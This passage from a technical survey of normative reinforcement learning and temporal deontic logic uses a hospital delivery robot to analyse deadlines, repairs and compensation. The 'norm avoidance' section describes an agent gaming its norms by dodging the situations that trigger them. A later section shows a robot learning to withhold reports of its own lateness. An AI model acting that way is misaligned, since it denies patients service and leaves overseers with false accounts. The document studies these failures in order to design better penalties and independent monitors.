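The bolts avoid the theorem by changing the objective from the probability of satisfying a formula to a sum of discounted rewards. Yang and colleagues leave open whether such modified objectives are learnable, but note that guarantees exist for ordinary discounted rewards. These guarantees are possible because discounting makes the distant future almost irrelevant. With γ = 0.9, violations at every step from step 100 onwards add up to less than 0.0003 of a violation now. A guarantee for this objective would therefore do very little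 to rule out violations at the end of a shift.

### Justified violations and norm avoidance

Two theses from 2026 address cases in which the penalties give the wrong result. Tulcan (2026), in *Built to Behave*, notes that the normative and ordered bolts allow violations only where the norms provide for them. Tulcan adds a value-based version, which treats norms as expressions of human values and permits a violation if those values justify it. On the ward, such a bolt might let the robot break the quiet norm to call for help when a patient falls, even if nobody had written an exception. The designer would have to specify the values and how each norm serves them.

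The agent in *What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent* learns under the supervision of advisors, which represent stakeholders such as the user or the manufacturer. The advisors exchange arguments about whether a norm applies in the current situation. The thesis also presents an algorithm that extracts these arguments automatically, so that people don't have to write them all by hand.

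The thesis also studies *norm avoidance*, in which an agent learns to game its norms, for example by deliberately bringing about a situation in which a norm no longer applies. Agents sometimes exploit flaws in a reward function in a similar way. The delivery norm can be avoided like this because its violation specification requires a *request*, so a robot that spends the night where no patient can call it never receives a penalty. Convex hull value iteration would give this behavior a perfect compliance score. The ward could close this loophole by adding another norm, such as G F≤5 *reachable*.

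## What the robot owes after a missed deadline

If the robot has not delivered within 10 minutes of a request, G(request → F≤10 deliver) becomes false and stays false whatever the robot does next. The ward therefore has to decide separately what the robot owes after that.

### Persisting, lapsing and new duties

To state duties that begin with a missed deadline, a designer needs a proposition for that moment:

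late = ¬deliver S=10 (request ∧ ¬deliver).

S=10 means that the request came exactly 10 minutes ago, so *late* is true at minute 10 of the example trace and at no other minute. Three things can happen to the duty at that point:

- It can **persist**. The patient still needs the medicine, so the ward adds G(late → F deliver), or G(late → F≤5 deliver) if it wants a violation that a monitor can detect. The delivery at minute 13 satisfies both formulas. Governatori calls such a duty perdurant and notes that missing its deadline typically triggers a penalty on top of the original duty.
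- It can **lapse**. Suppose the patient has asked the robot to wake her within 10 minutes so that she can catch a train. After the train has left, the call is useless, and the ward may even want a ban such as G(late → G≤60 ¬call). A call at minute 13 would then be a second violation.
- A **new duty** can replace the old one or join it. The duty to tell a nurse is G(late → F≤2 report).

The next table shows what the robot still owes at the end of each minute of the example trace.

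| Duty | Formula for "still owed" | 0–9 | 10 | 11 | 12 | 13 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deliver, if the duty persists | ¬deliver S (request ∧ ¬deliver) | yes | yes | yes | yes | no |
| Deliver, if the duty lapses | ¬deliver S≤9 (request ∧ ¬deliver) | yes | no | no | no | no |
| Report, if the duty lapses | ¬report S≤1 (late ∧ ¬report) | no | yes | yes | no | no |

The trace contains no report, so the robot breaks a second norm at minute 12, before the medicine arrives.

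A persisting duty can overlap with new ones. If another request comes at minute 8, the robot owes one medicine that is overdue from minute 10 and another that is due by minute 18. Some logics cannot represent this overlap. Mellema and Dignum concede that two obligations with different deadlines cannot hold at the same time under their definition.

### A timed version of Chisholm's puzzle

The duty to report a delay is a contrary-to-duty obligation, because it applies only when the robot violates another obligation. Laws contain many such obligations. *Logical Modalities within the European AI Act* (2025) gives the example of Article 20, where a violation triggers a duty to take corrective action.

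Standard deontic logic, the classic logic of obligation, cannot represent duties that arise from a missed deadline. It counts something as obligatory if it is true in every ideal world, where everything is as it should be. *Modeling Contrary-to-Duty with CP-nets* (2020) explains that a contrary-to-duty obligation applies only in a world that is already less than ideal, and that complying with it does not make that world ideal. In an ideal ward, no delivery is late and nobody reports a delay, so the logic yields no duty to report one.

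The philosopher Roderick Chisholm turned this difficulty into a puzzle in 1963. A timed version for the ward has four statements:

1. The robot ought to deliver within 10 minutes.
2. It ought to be the case that if the robot delivers within 10 minutes, it does not report a delay.
3. If the robot does not deliver within 10 minutes, it ought to report a delay.
4. The robot does not deliver within 10 minutes.

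The first two statements imply that the robot ought not to report a delay, since it is punctual in every ideal world and punctual robots have nothing to report. The last two imply that it ought to report one. Standard deontic logic treats these conclusions as a contradiction, even though the statements look consistent. Governatori and Rotolo (2006), in *Logic of Violations*, say that the crisis of this logic is strongly related to such puzzles.

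Adding time removes the contradiction here because the two duties hold at different minutes. At minute 5 the robot can still be on time, and its best course includes no report. At minute 10 it can no longer be on time, and its best remaining course includes a report by minute 12.

This solution works only if the second duty begins after the violation. In Chisholm's original example it begins earlier, because the man ought to tell his neighbours that he is coming before he sets out to help them. Suppose, similarly, that the robot should wake the patient at minute 5 if the medicine will be on time, and let her sleep if it won't. At minute 5 the robot hasn't violated anything yet, so it has to act on a prediction. If the lift has failed and the robot cannot arrive before minute 13, it should let her sleep. The case is less clear if the robot could arrive on time but is going to make another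 trip first.

Time doesn't help either when both duties apply at the same moment. In the standard example, the "gentle murder", you ought not to kill, but if you kill, you ought to kill gently. Similarly, a robot that enters a room during a ban should at least enter quietly.

### Why one LTL formula is not enough

The obvious way to give a planner both of the ward's norms is to join them:

G(request → F≤10 deliver) ∧ G(late → F≤2 report).

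Neufeld, Bartocci and Ciabattoni (2022), in *On Normative Reinforcement Learning via Safe Reinforcement Learning*, prove that the second norm is then redundant. If the first half of the formula is true, *late* is never true, so the second half holds automatically and the whole formula is equivalent to its first half.

After a violation, the formula therefore cannot guide the robot:

| What the robot does after minute 10 | Delivery norm | Reporting norm | Both joined |
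|---|---|---|---|
| Reports at minute 11, delivers at minute 13 | false | true | false |
| Delivers at minute 13 without a report | false | false | false |
| Neither | false | false | false |

A planner that maximizes the probability of satisfying the joined formula gives all three courses a probability of zero.

Neufeld and colleagues also consider *weak compliance*, which permits a violation if the agent fulfils the duty that the violation triggers. This creates the opposite problem, because the primary duty becomes redundant unless other norms depend on it. If none do, the robot only has to satisfy G(late → F≤2 report), which it can do without ever leaving its charger by reporting every missed delivery. In the murder example, weak compliance would permit killing as long as it is done gently.

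Neufeld and colleagues illustrate both problems with the merchant from their learning experiments. A "pacifist" merchant must avoid dangerous areas, and if it enters one, it must hand its goods to the bandits instead of fighting. The formula for full compliance reduces to G ¬*danger*. Since every way to the market passes through a dangerous area, the merchant can never leave home. Under weak compliance, its most profitable lawful path goes through both dangerous areas. They worked out these paths by hand because the tool that would have enforced the formulas was still under development.

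The merchant behaved as intended under a *normative supervisor*, a program that removes forbidden actions at each step and offers the "lesser evil" if no lawful action remains. But the supervisor checks only for immediate violations, so it cannot make a robot leave the pharmacy in time.

### A fallback inside the rule

The SLEEC language puts the repair in the rule: "when Request then Deliver within 10 minutes otherwise Report within 2 minutes". The second time limit starts when the first runs out. *Timed Dyadic Deontic Logic*, by Kharraz, Leucker and Schneider, has a similar "reparation" operator, which it combines with time intervals for deadlines. It also defines when a trace satisfies a norm and when it violates one.

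As a single temporal formula, the rule is

G(request → (F≤10 deliver ∨ F[10,12] report)),

where F[10,12] covers only the minutes from 10 to 12 after the request. This formula has the defect of weak compliance, because it is true both of a punctual robot and of a late robot that reports. A simple solution is to evaluate the delivery norm separately as well:

| Outcome | F≤10 deliver | F≤10 deliver ∨ F[10,12] report |
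|---|---|---|
| On time | true | true |
| Late and reported | false | true |
| Late and not reported | false | false |

Counting the true formulas gives a score of 2 for compliance, 1 for a violation with its repair, and 0 for a violation without one. *Modeling Contrary-to-Duty with CP-nets* considers these three levels of preference necessary, in that order.

### Two deadlines in a row

Gasparini, Norman and colleagues (2015), in *Collective Imperatives and Deadlines*, apply chained deadlines to a coast guard patrol of drones, helicopters and boats. When an unauthorized boat enters a restricted area, some member of the patrol must intercept it within 3 time steps. If nobody does, some member must send a report to headquarters within another 3 steps. If the boat enters at step 0, the patrol has until step 3 to intercept it and, if it fails, until step 6 to send the report.

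Their monitor repeats three stages:

1. It ends duties that the patrol has fulfilled or that have expired.
2. It checks the remaining duties for violations and records any it finds.
3. It activates new duties. The recorded violation of the interception norm is what activates the reporting norm.

Each active duty has its own timer, which avoids storing the current time and keeps the number of states finite. Even so, checking is slow. With three patrol members, two intruding boats and all the norms, the model checker explored 870,165 states in 25 hours. When Gasparini and colleagues shortened both deadlines to one step, it explored 75,245 states in 16 minutes.

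When the patrol violates the interception duty, that duty expires and a duty to report replaces it. The interception duty also expires if the boat leaves the area, so a boat that leaves after 2 steps causes no violation and nobody has to report it. If headquarters wants to know about every intruder, the boat's arrival must trigger the reporting norm.

In the patrol example, Gasparini and colleagues tried to require that *exactly one* member intercept each boat. The model checker found a run in which a drone intercepted the boat, the duty counted as fulfilled, and a helicopter joined later without any violation. They fixed this by adding a separate ban on a second interceptor. On the ward, a nurse who hears of the delay may fetch the medicine while the robot is still on its way, so the ward also needs a separate ban on second doses.

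### Does compensation count as compliance?

In *Logic of Violations*, Governatori and Rotolo study chains of duties of any length. They write a ⊗ b for a duty to do a, with b as compensation if the agent violates a. Governatori and Rotolo (2019), in *Time and compensation mechanisms in checking legal compliance*, add time to this logic, so that it can handle different types of obligation with different temporal constraints. A chain for the ward might be

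deliver within 10 ⊗ report within 2 ⊗ alert the supervisor within 3.

If each time limit starts when the previous duty fails, the three deadlines are minutes 10, 12 and 15. The type of each duty matters as well as its time limit. *Thou Shalt is not You Will*, which defines a version of ⊗ for LTL, criticizes a formula that treats compensation as a maintenance obligation when the legal text suggests an achievement obligation. A duty to inform a nurse should also be an achievement obligation, because a maintenance obligation would require the robot to report at every minute until the deadline.

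As written, the chain doesn't require the robot to deliver the medicine after missing the deadline. If the robot must still deliver it, the second duty has to be "report within 2 *and* deliver within 5".

According to Governatori and Rotolo, an agent that fulfils a compensatory duty is in many cases still in a legally acceptable situation. Governatori defines compensation recursively. A violation is compensated if the agent fulfils the compensatory duties, or violates them but compensates for those violations. If the robot in the example alerts the supervisor at minute 14, the alert compensates for the missing report, and so indirectly for the late delivery. Governatori also gives a stricter, non-recursive definition, under which the late delivery remains uncompensated.

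Even the stricter definition is too lenient for the ward. *Thou Shalt is not You Will* allows for duties that respond to a violation without legally compensating it, and the report to the nurse seems to be one. Interest on a late payment can compensate the creditor, but a report doesn't undo three minutes of pain. The ward's log should record the violation and the repair separately.

### A merchant forced into danger

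Normative restraining bolts solve the problem of the joined formula by giving each norm its own penalty. After a violation, the agent can still avoid the second penalty by carrying out the repair.

Neufeld and colleagues tested this on the pacifist merchant by forcing it to keep moving towards the market, which took it through the first dangerous area. They manually set a penalty of 5 for entering a dangerous area and 120 for failing to hand over the goods during an attack. The merchant gave up its goods in the first area and then avoided the second, although the route through the second had more resources. This result depends on resetting the automaton after each violation, because without the reset the merchant would have faced no further penalty for entering the second area.

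Neufeld and colleagues later used the method that computes the smallest sufficient penalties and obtained 2.9 and 67.7 for the same two norms. The norms don't conflict, since a merchant under attack can always hand over its goods, which is presumably why their ranking made no difference.

In the test with the sunset deadline, the ban on dangerous areas needed a penalty of 57.5. It probably needs only 2.9 here because the duty to give up the goods already makes entering those areas unprofitable. The comparison is not exact, since only the pacifist merchant had to keep moving towards the market.

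Neufeld and colleagues combined a forced violation with a repair duty in their Pac-Man experiments. The player had to eat a ghost by a deadline but was also banned from eating ghosts, and they added a rule that it must give up a turn after eating one. An agent trained without norms broke the turn rule for about 93 percent of the ghosts it ate. With all three norms, the agent trained with proximal policy optimization ate 1.10 ghosts per game and broke the turn rule for about one ghost in 340.

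The weaker learning method, the deep Q-network, also did better with the repair duty. It missed the deadline in 12 percent of games, down from 41 percent, and won 77 percent, up from 18 percent. The repair duty may not have caused the improvement, because Neufeld and colleagues searched for new penalties for each set of norms.

### When a repair becomes a price

If a repair takes little away from a robot's other work, the robot can choose to break the norm and make the repair instead. Suppose the robot loses 12 points of other work by making a punctual trip to a distant bed, but loses 1 point by sending a report that makes a nurse bring the medicine. Let r₁ be the penalty for missing the deadline and r₂ the penalty for not reporting it.

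| Choice | Total cost | r₁ = 0, r₂ = 50 | r₁ = 5, r₂ = 50 | r₁ = 15, r₂ = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deliver on time | 12 | 12 | 12 | **12** |
| Stay and report | r₁ + 1 | **1** | **6** | 16 |
| Stay and say nothing | r₁ + r₂ | 50 | 55 | 20 |

If lateness itself carries no penalty, as under weak compliance, the robot stays where it is and reports. Raising r₂ doesn't change this, because the robot avoids that penalty by reporting. The robot makes the trip only if r₁ is more than 11. For the pacifist merchant, a small penalty for entering danger is enough, because its repair is to give up all its goods.

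If the lift fails and a punctual delivery is impossible, the robot receives the lateness penalty r₁ whether or not it reports, so it reports as long as r₂ is more than 1. A high r₁ therefore doesn't discourage reporting. But if the ward learned of late deliveries only from the robot's reports, the robot would lose r₂ by staying silent and r₁ + 1 by reporting. With r₁ = 15 and r₂ = 5, it would learn not to report. The penalty for lateness should therefore come from an independent monitor.

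A designer can also use priorities instead of penalties. In *Severity-Sensitive Robustness Analysis in Normative Systems*, Gasparini, Norman and colleagues object to treating penalties as a measure of severity. If a robbery typically leads to 6 months in prison and a murder to 25 years, adding up the sentences would make 50 robberies equivalent to one murder. Their method instead ranks norms by severity in a partial order, which can leave some pairs unranked. Situation A is better than situation B if A complies with a norm that B violates, and that norm is more severe than every norm that A violates and B complies with.

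For the ward's two norms, this gives the same three levels as the pair of formulas above. A model checker can then test whether the robot can reach a goal without any violation at or above a given severity. Each norm in this method is a condition on a single state, so the designer has to supply labels such as *late*.

### When the repair is late too

In the example, the deadline for the report passes at minute 12, and the duty to report can then, as before, persist, lapse or trigger a further duty. As with the delivery, a normative restraining bolt gives the robot no reason to report once it has received the penalty. A designer who wants the report even at minute 20 therefore has to penalize each further minute without one.

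Whether the duty to report should persist after a late delivery depends on what the report is for. If it is meant to let a nurse fetch the medicine, it is pointless once the robot has delivered at minute 13, so the duty can end with the delivery: G(late → F≤2 (report ∨ deliver)). If the ward wants to find out why deliveries are late, the duty should persist after minute 13.

A longer chain only postpones the problem, because once the robot has missed the last deadline, the chain no longer distinguishes between its options. The last duty therefore needs to persist or fall to someone else. A robot that has missed both the delivery and the report may have a flat battery or no network connection, which would probably also prevent it from alerting the supervisor. *Logical Modalities within the European AI Act* also describes contrary-to-duty obligations involving several agents, where violations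 by a notified body, an organization that assesses AI systems, create a further obligation. On the ward, a timer outside the robot could start when the request is made and alert the supervisor at minute 12 if neither the delivery nor a report has arrived.

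## Whether a temporal formula can state an obligation

After the late delivery, G(request → F≤10 deliver) is false, but the norm still applies. The robot ought to have arrived by minute 10, and it ought to be on time for the next patient. An LTL formula describes what happens on a trace, whereas a norm concerns what ought to happen and stays in force when an agent breaks it. In *Thou Shalt is not You Will*, Governatori doubts that LTL is suitable for norms because of this difference. In *No Time for Compliance*, Governatori and Hashmi (2015) raise the same doubt about using LTL to check business processes.

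The objection is hardest to answer for permissions. Suppose two hospitals run the same robot for a night. One permits it to enter room 5 and the other forbids it, but the robot stays out in both and produces identical traces. Every LTL formula about the robot's behaviour then has the same truth value in both hospitals, so no such formula can mean "the robot may enter room 5".

### A fictional privacy act

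Governatori's own example is a fictional Privacy Act with three sections:

1. Collecting personal information is forbidden without a court order.
2. Destroying illegally collected personal information before accessing it is a defence against the illegal collection.
3. Collecting medical information is forbidden unless the collector is permitted to collect personal information.

A company without a court order collects both personal and medical information at step 1 and destroys the personal information at step 2. Destroying the personal information excuses collecting it, but the company was never permitted to collect it. Collecting the medical information was therefore forbidden too, and nothing excuses collecting it. Governatori asked about a dozen legal professionals, including high court judges, and all agreed that collecting the medical information was illegal.

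The encoding uses G for prohibitions and F for permissions. An act is permitted if refraining from it is not obligatory, and F φ likewise means ¬G¬φ. For the defence, Governatori defines φ ⊗ ψ as true if φ always holds, or if φ fails at some moment and ψ holds then or later. With readable names, the formulas are:

- N1: ¬order → (¬personal ⊗ destroy)
- N2: order → F personal
- N3: G ¬personal → G ¬medical
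- N4: F personal → F medical

The company's trace satisfies all four:

1. N1 holds because the destruction at step 2 follows the collection at step 1.
2. N2 holds because there is no court order.
3. N3 holds because its left side is false. The company did collect personal information.
4. N4 holds because the company collected both kinds.

The encoding therefore classifies an illegal course of action as compliant. The mistake is in N3, which translates "collecting personal information is forbidden" as "the company never collects personal information". Once the company breaks the first ban, the formula treats that ban as absent, so the second ban no longer applies either.

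Other traces reveal more errors:

| What the company does | Under the Act | Under N1–N4 |
|---|---|---|
| No order; collects both kinds, then destroys the personal information | illegal | compliant |
| No order; collects only personal information, then destroys it | excused | breaks N4 |
| No order; collects only medical information | illegal | breaks N3 |
| Has an order throughout; collects nothing | compliant | breaks N2 |
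| Receives an order at step 3 and collects both kinds in that step | compliant | breaks N1 |

Only the third verdict is right. Governatori notes that this encoding makes F personal and F medical equivalent, and calls the side effect harmless for the paper's purpose. But the equivalence means a company must collect both kinds of information or neither, which is why the verdict in the second row is wrong.

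### What the argument assumes

The paradox depends on several choices in the encoding:

- A permission is the temporal dual of a prohibition, so "permitted" becomes "will happen at some point".
- When one norm mentions the status of another, as Section 3 does, the encoding inserts the other norm's formula instead of the facts that determine its status.
- A trace complies if it makes every formula true, so an excused violation has to count as true.
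- The atomic propositions describe only facts, such as collections and court orders, and never duties.

Governatori acknowledges that F is an odd choice for permissions, but argues that without it LTL has no permissions at all. Governatori also concedes that the paper refutes only one encoding, not LTL itself. Someone could list all the lawful traces and construct formulas that fit them. Governatori considers this useless, because people would have to do the legal reasoning first, and a check against the same traces would always succeed.

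The argument about the two hospitals depends only on the last assumption. One reply to the objection is to keep that assumption but require less of the formula. Another is to add propositions about duties.

### Keeping the norm outside the formula

Alechina, Dastani and Logan (2018), in a special issue on *Normative Multi-Agent Systems* edited by Villata, answer the objection directly. They don't translate "forbidden" or "permitted" at all, and use LTL only to sort traces:

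- Fully compliant: G(order ∨ (¬personal ∧ ¬medical))
- Weakly compliant: F(¬order ∧ personal) ∧ G((¬order ∧ personal) → F destroy) ∧ G(¬order → ¬medical)
- Violating: F(¬order ∧ (medical ∨ (personal ∧ ¬F destroy)))

(The first formula is slightly shortened.) Every trace satisfies exactly one of the three formulas, and together they classify all five cases in the table correctly. The paradoxical trace is a violation because the company collects medical information without an order.

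This also answers part of the charge of uselessness. The formulas come from the text of the Act, not from the traces of a particular system, so a new system can fail a check against them. Alechina, Dastani and Logan add that real law would set a time limit for destroying the data, which would also let a monitor detect a failure to destroy it.

The idea of defining obligation through violation goes back to Anderson's *A Reduction of Deontic Logic to Alethic Modal Logic* (1958), where "alethic" refers to necessity and possibility. Let s mean that someone has violated a norm. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Deontic Logic* (2006) explains, the reduction defines "φ is obligatory" as

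□(¬φ → s),

where □ means "necessarily". One axiom, ¬□s, ensures that violations are avoidable. It follows that φ and ¬φ cannot both be obligatory. If they were, s would follow from ¬φ and also from φ, so s would be necessary.

According to the encyclopedia, this definition may be circular, because "someone has violated a norm" already involves the idea of an obligation. Anderson originally read s as a sanction or liability to one, which avoids the circularity but makes the definition less clearly correct. The circularity is harmless for a robot, because the ward decides what counts as a violation and the formula only has to detect it.

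### What this reply loses

A set of violation formulas contains the results of legal reasoning but not the reasoning itself, so someone has to revise the formulas when the law changes. Suppose parliament amends Section 1 so that a person's consent also permits the collection of personal information. Consent then permits the collection of medical information too, without any change to Section 3, because Section 3 refers to the permission in Section 1. But someone has to replace *order* with *order* ∨ *consent* throughout the three formulas, including in the parts about medical information.

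The formulas also cannot distinguish an explicit permission from the absence of a ban. Suppose a doctor has permitted the robot to use the goods lift, and no rule mentions the staff lift. Using either lift violates nothing, so the violation formula does not record the difference. The difference matters if the ward later bans all lifts at night "unless someone has given permission", because the robot may then still use the goods lift but not the staff lift.

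### Adding obligations to the logic

DeoTEL, the logic of Soldà and colleagues, adds duties to a temporal logic. Here, Ob φ means "φ is obligatory", Forb φ means "φ is forbidden" and Perm φ means "φ is permitted", to avoid confusion with the temporal operators. DeoTEL also has two kinds of negation: ∼φ means that there is explicit evidence against φ, while ¬φ means only that there is no evidence for it. DeoTEL defines Perm φ as ∼Forb φ, so permission requires explicit evidence against a prohibition.

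An obligation can be true in the same state as its violation, which is Ob φ ∧ ∼φ. This is what the LTL encoding of the Privacy Act lacked. In DeoTEL, the bans and permissions can follow the text closely:

- G(¬Perm personal → Forb personal)
- G(order → Perm personal)
- G(¬Perm medical → Forb medical)
- G(Perm personal → Perm medical)

The paradoxical trace contains no order and therefore no permission, so both kinds of collection are forbidden at step 1. The company violates both bans, and destroying the personal information makes up for only one of them. The amendment about consent requires one new rule, G(consent → Perm personal), and the permission to collect medical information follows.

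For duties that last, DeoTEL uses the repeater mentioned earlier. Write Rep[S](φ) for a repeater with content φ and a set S of stopping conditions. Its exact rules are:

1. Whenever the repeater is in force, φ is true.
2. If the repeater is in force and no condition in S is true now, it is also in force at the next step, unless a norm explicitly cancels it there.

A maintenance obligation to keep *a* true until *d* is Rep[d](Ob a), which makes *a* obligatory at every step. An achievement obligation is

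Rep[d, a]((d ∨ a) → Ob a).

Here the repeater keeps the duty pending, and Ob a becomes true only when the agent does *a* or the deadline arrives. In the ward example, let *time-up* be true at minute 10. If the robot delivers at minute 7, Ob deliver is true at that minute and the robot fulfils it. If it delivers late, Ob deliver becomes true at minute 10, the robot violates it once, and the repeater ends.

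A violation requires explicit evidence that the robot did not deliver, so a gap in the log is not enough. The ward could add the rule G(¬deliver → ∼deliver), which treats an unrecorded delivery as one that did not happen. As with restraining bolts, separate requests need separate labels, because otherwise they share one repeater.

### Quarantine and a clash at the deadline

Soldà and colleagues illustrate the logic with rules for a pandemic:

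- **A:** A positive test obliges you to quarantine until a later test is negative.
- **B:** Anyone already in quarantine at the time of a positive test must report the quarantine before the negative test.
- **C:** While you are violating the duty to quarantine, you must not report that you are in quarantine.
- **D:** If you violate the duty to quarantine, you must pay a fine by the end of the month.

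Rule A is a maintenance obligation, and B and D create achievement obligations. Rule C applies separately at each step. Suppose someone tests positive on day 0, leaves quarantine on day 2 and tests negative on day 3, having reported nothing before then.

| Day | What happens | Duty to quarantine | Reporting |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | positive test, in quarantine | fulfilled | due later |
| 1 | in quarantine | fulfilled | due later |
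| 2 | out of quarantine | violated | due later, but forbidden today |
| 3 | negative test, out of quarantine | violated | obligatory and forbidden |

On day 3 the deadline for reporting arrives, so rule B makes the report obligatory while rule C forbids it. Standard deontic logic treats this as a contradiction. In DeoTEL, the rules have a model if and only if the record shows whether the person reported. Reporting fulfills B and violates C, and not reporting does the reverse.

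The clash depends on whether a maintenance obligation still applies in the state where its deadline arrives. In DeoTEL it does, so the person is violating rule A on the day of the negative test. If the duty to quarantine ended just before the test, rule C would not apply on day 3 and there would be no clash. The person could also have avoided the clash by reporting on day 0 or day 1.

### Cancelling or suspending a duty

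Another rule cancels the duties to quarantine and to report when the lockdown ends. If the lockdown ends on day 2, neither duty's repeater continues from day 1 to day 2, and leaving quarantine is no longer a violation. A fine for an earlier violation remains due because the rule does not cancel the fine's repeater.

As printed, the rules contradict each other if someone tests positive on the day the lockdown ends, because Rule A starts its repeater in the same state in which the new rule negates it. Rule B also contradicts the new rule that day if the person is already in quarantine. Limiting Rules A and B to days on which the lockdown does not end would solve this.

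An emergency should suspend the duty to quarantine without cancelling it. Soldà and colleagues rewrite rule A so that quarantine is obligatory unless there is explicit permission to leave. An emergency creates this permission, which lasts until someone resolves the emergency. The repeater for quarantine keeps running in the meantime, so the duty returns once the permission ends.

Permissions can have deadlines too. Permission to leave during an emergency can be used any number of times, so its repeater stops only at the deadline. A customer can return a product only once, so the repeater for that right stops at the return or the deadline, whichever comes first.

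### Why one missed deadline becomes many

A simpler design would put a whole temporal formula inside the obligation operator, as in "it is obligatory that you pay by January". Soldà and colleagues reject this design because of a problem related to Ross's paradox. In standard deontic logic, if φ logically implies ψ, then Ob φ implies Ob ψ. A duty to post a letter therefore implies a duty to post it or burn it.

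Under the same rule, a duty with a deadline implies a duty for every later deadline. Paying by January implies paying by any later date, so a duty to pay by January implies a duty to pay by February, by March and so on. On the ward, a duty to deliver within 10 minutes would imply duties to deliver within 11 minutes, 12 minutes and so on. A delivery at minute 13 would violate the duties with deadlines of 10, 11 and 12 minutes and fulfil the rest. If the robot sampled the ward once a second, the same delivery would violate 180 duties. No one could then tell from a log how many of the ward's own norms the robot had broken.

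A repeater avoids this because it is an atomic proposition, and the logic does not derive other repeaters from it. But this also rules out some reasonable conclusions. For example, DeoTEL does not derive a duty to deliver within 15 minutes from a duty to deliver within 10.

### What the extra logic costs

Deciding whether a set of DeoTEL formulas has a model is EXPSPACE-complete, so it can require memory exponential in the size of the set. For LTL, polynomial memory is enough. Soldà and colleagues identify a PSPACE-complete fragment that covers all their examples and can express classical planning problems with duties. In this fragment, rules refer only to the present and the next state, their conclusions contain no "or", and no conclusion can support itself through a loop.

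This is the fragment that translates into LTL. The resulting formulas contain extra propositions for the duties, so LTL can handle obligations if the trace records duties as well as behaviour. The two hospitals would then have different traces, because the label "entry to room 5 is forbidden" would be true in only one of them. But someone still has to supply the rules for when such labels are true, and DeoTEL provides a language for those rules. Soldà and colleagues have not yet implemented DeoTEL, though they show how to translate it for existing solvers.

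### Duties that belong to an agent

DeoTEL's duties are not assigned to particular agents. In *A discrete-time temporal deontic STIT logic based on interpreted systems*, Rong and Ding (2025) combine "next" and "until" with the operator "agent *i* sees to it that" and a separate "ought" for each agent. They prove that their axioms yield exactly the valid formulas and that an algorithm can decide whether a formula is valid.

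The logic can express the power to change duties. For example, a nurse may be able to release the robot from its duty to deliver, starting at the next step. The nurse cannot change the robot's duties at the present step, because the logic treats them as fixed.

In one of Rong and Ding's examples, a borrower must pay interest until the loan is repaid. They write this with an ordinary until, which requires the loan to be repaid eventually, so the formula is false if the borrower owes and pays interest forever. Even with an explicit "ought", a temporal operator outside it still describes what will happen. The logic also rules out conflicting duties for one agent, so it could not represent the clash on day 3 of the quarantine.

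### What a robot needs

Violation formulas are enough for a robot that only plans. It has to know which norms each course of action would break, and the ward can assign the penalties outside the logic. The problem of the two hospitals does not affect such a robot, because it compares different traces under the same set of norms.

A robot can also adopt new norms this way. *A Semantic Framework for Socially Adaptive Agents* (van Riemsdijk, Dennis and colleagues, 2015) describes an agent that receives LTL norms while it is running. At each step, the agent takes an action it would have chosen anyway if that action complies with the norms, and otherwise takes any available action that does. In the paper's example, a rescue robot that enters a room must send a message before it leaves. The translated norm contains an extra proposition, "waiting", which passes from step to step until the robot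 sends the message. This proposition is similar to a repeater but has no rule for cancelling it. Because the agent doesn't look ahead, it can reach a state where no action complies. The framework leaves duties that follow a violation to a separate component.

The dialogue system described earlier also doesn't need a deontic logic to explain a choice between two plans, since it only compares the violations in each plan. But a visitor may ask whether the robot is allowed to discuss a diagnosis, and why. To answer "yes, because the patient has consented", the robot must represent the permission and the rule that created it, and a violation formula contains neither.

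The ward can also make many revisions without a deontic logic. If it stores each norm as a record of its condition, content, deadline and sanction, like the conditional norms of Alechina and colleagues, it can change a time limit in the record and regenerate the formula. This method becomes unreliable when one norm depends on the status of another, as in Section 3 of the Privacy Act. For such norms, a language like DeoTEL seems worth using. The ward could run the deontic reasoning whenever its rules change and give the planner the resulting violation formulas, so the robot would not have to repeat that reasoning while it works.
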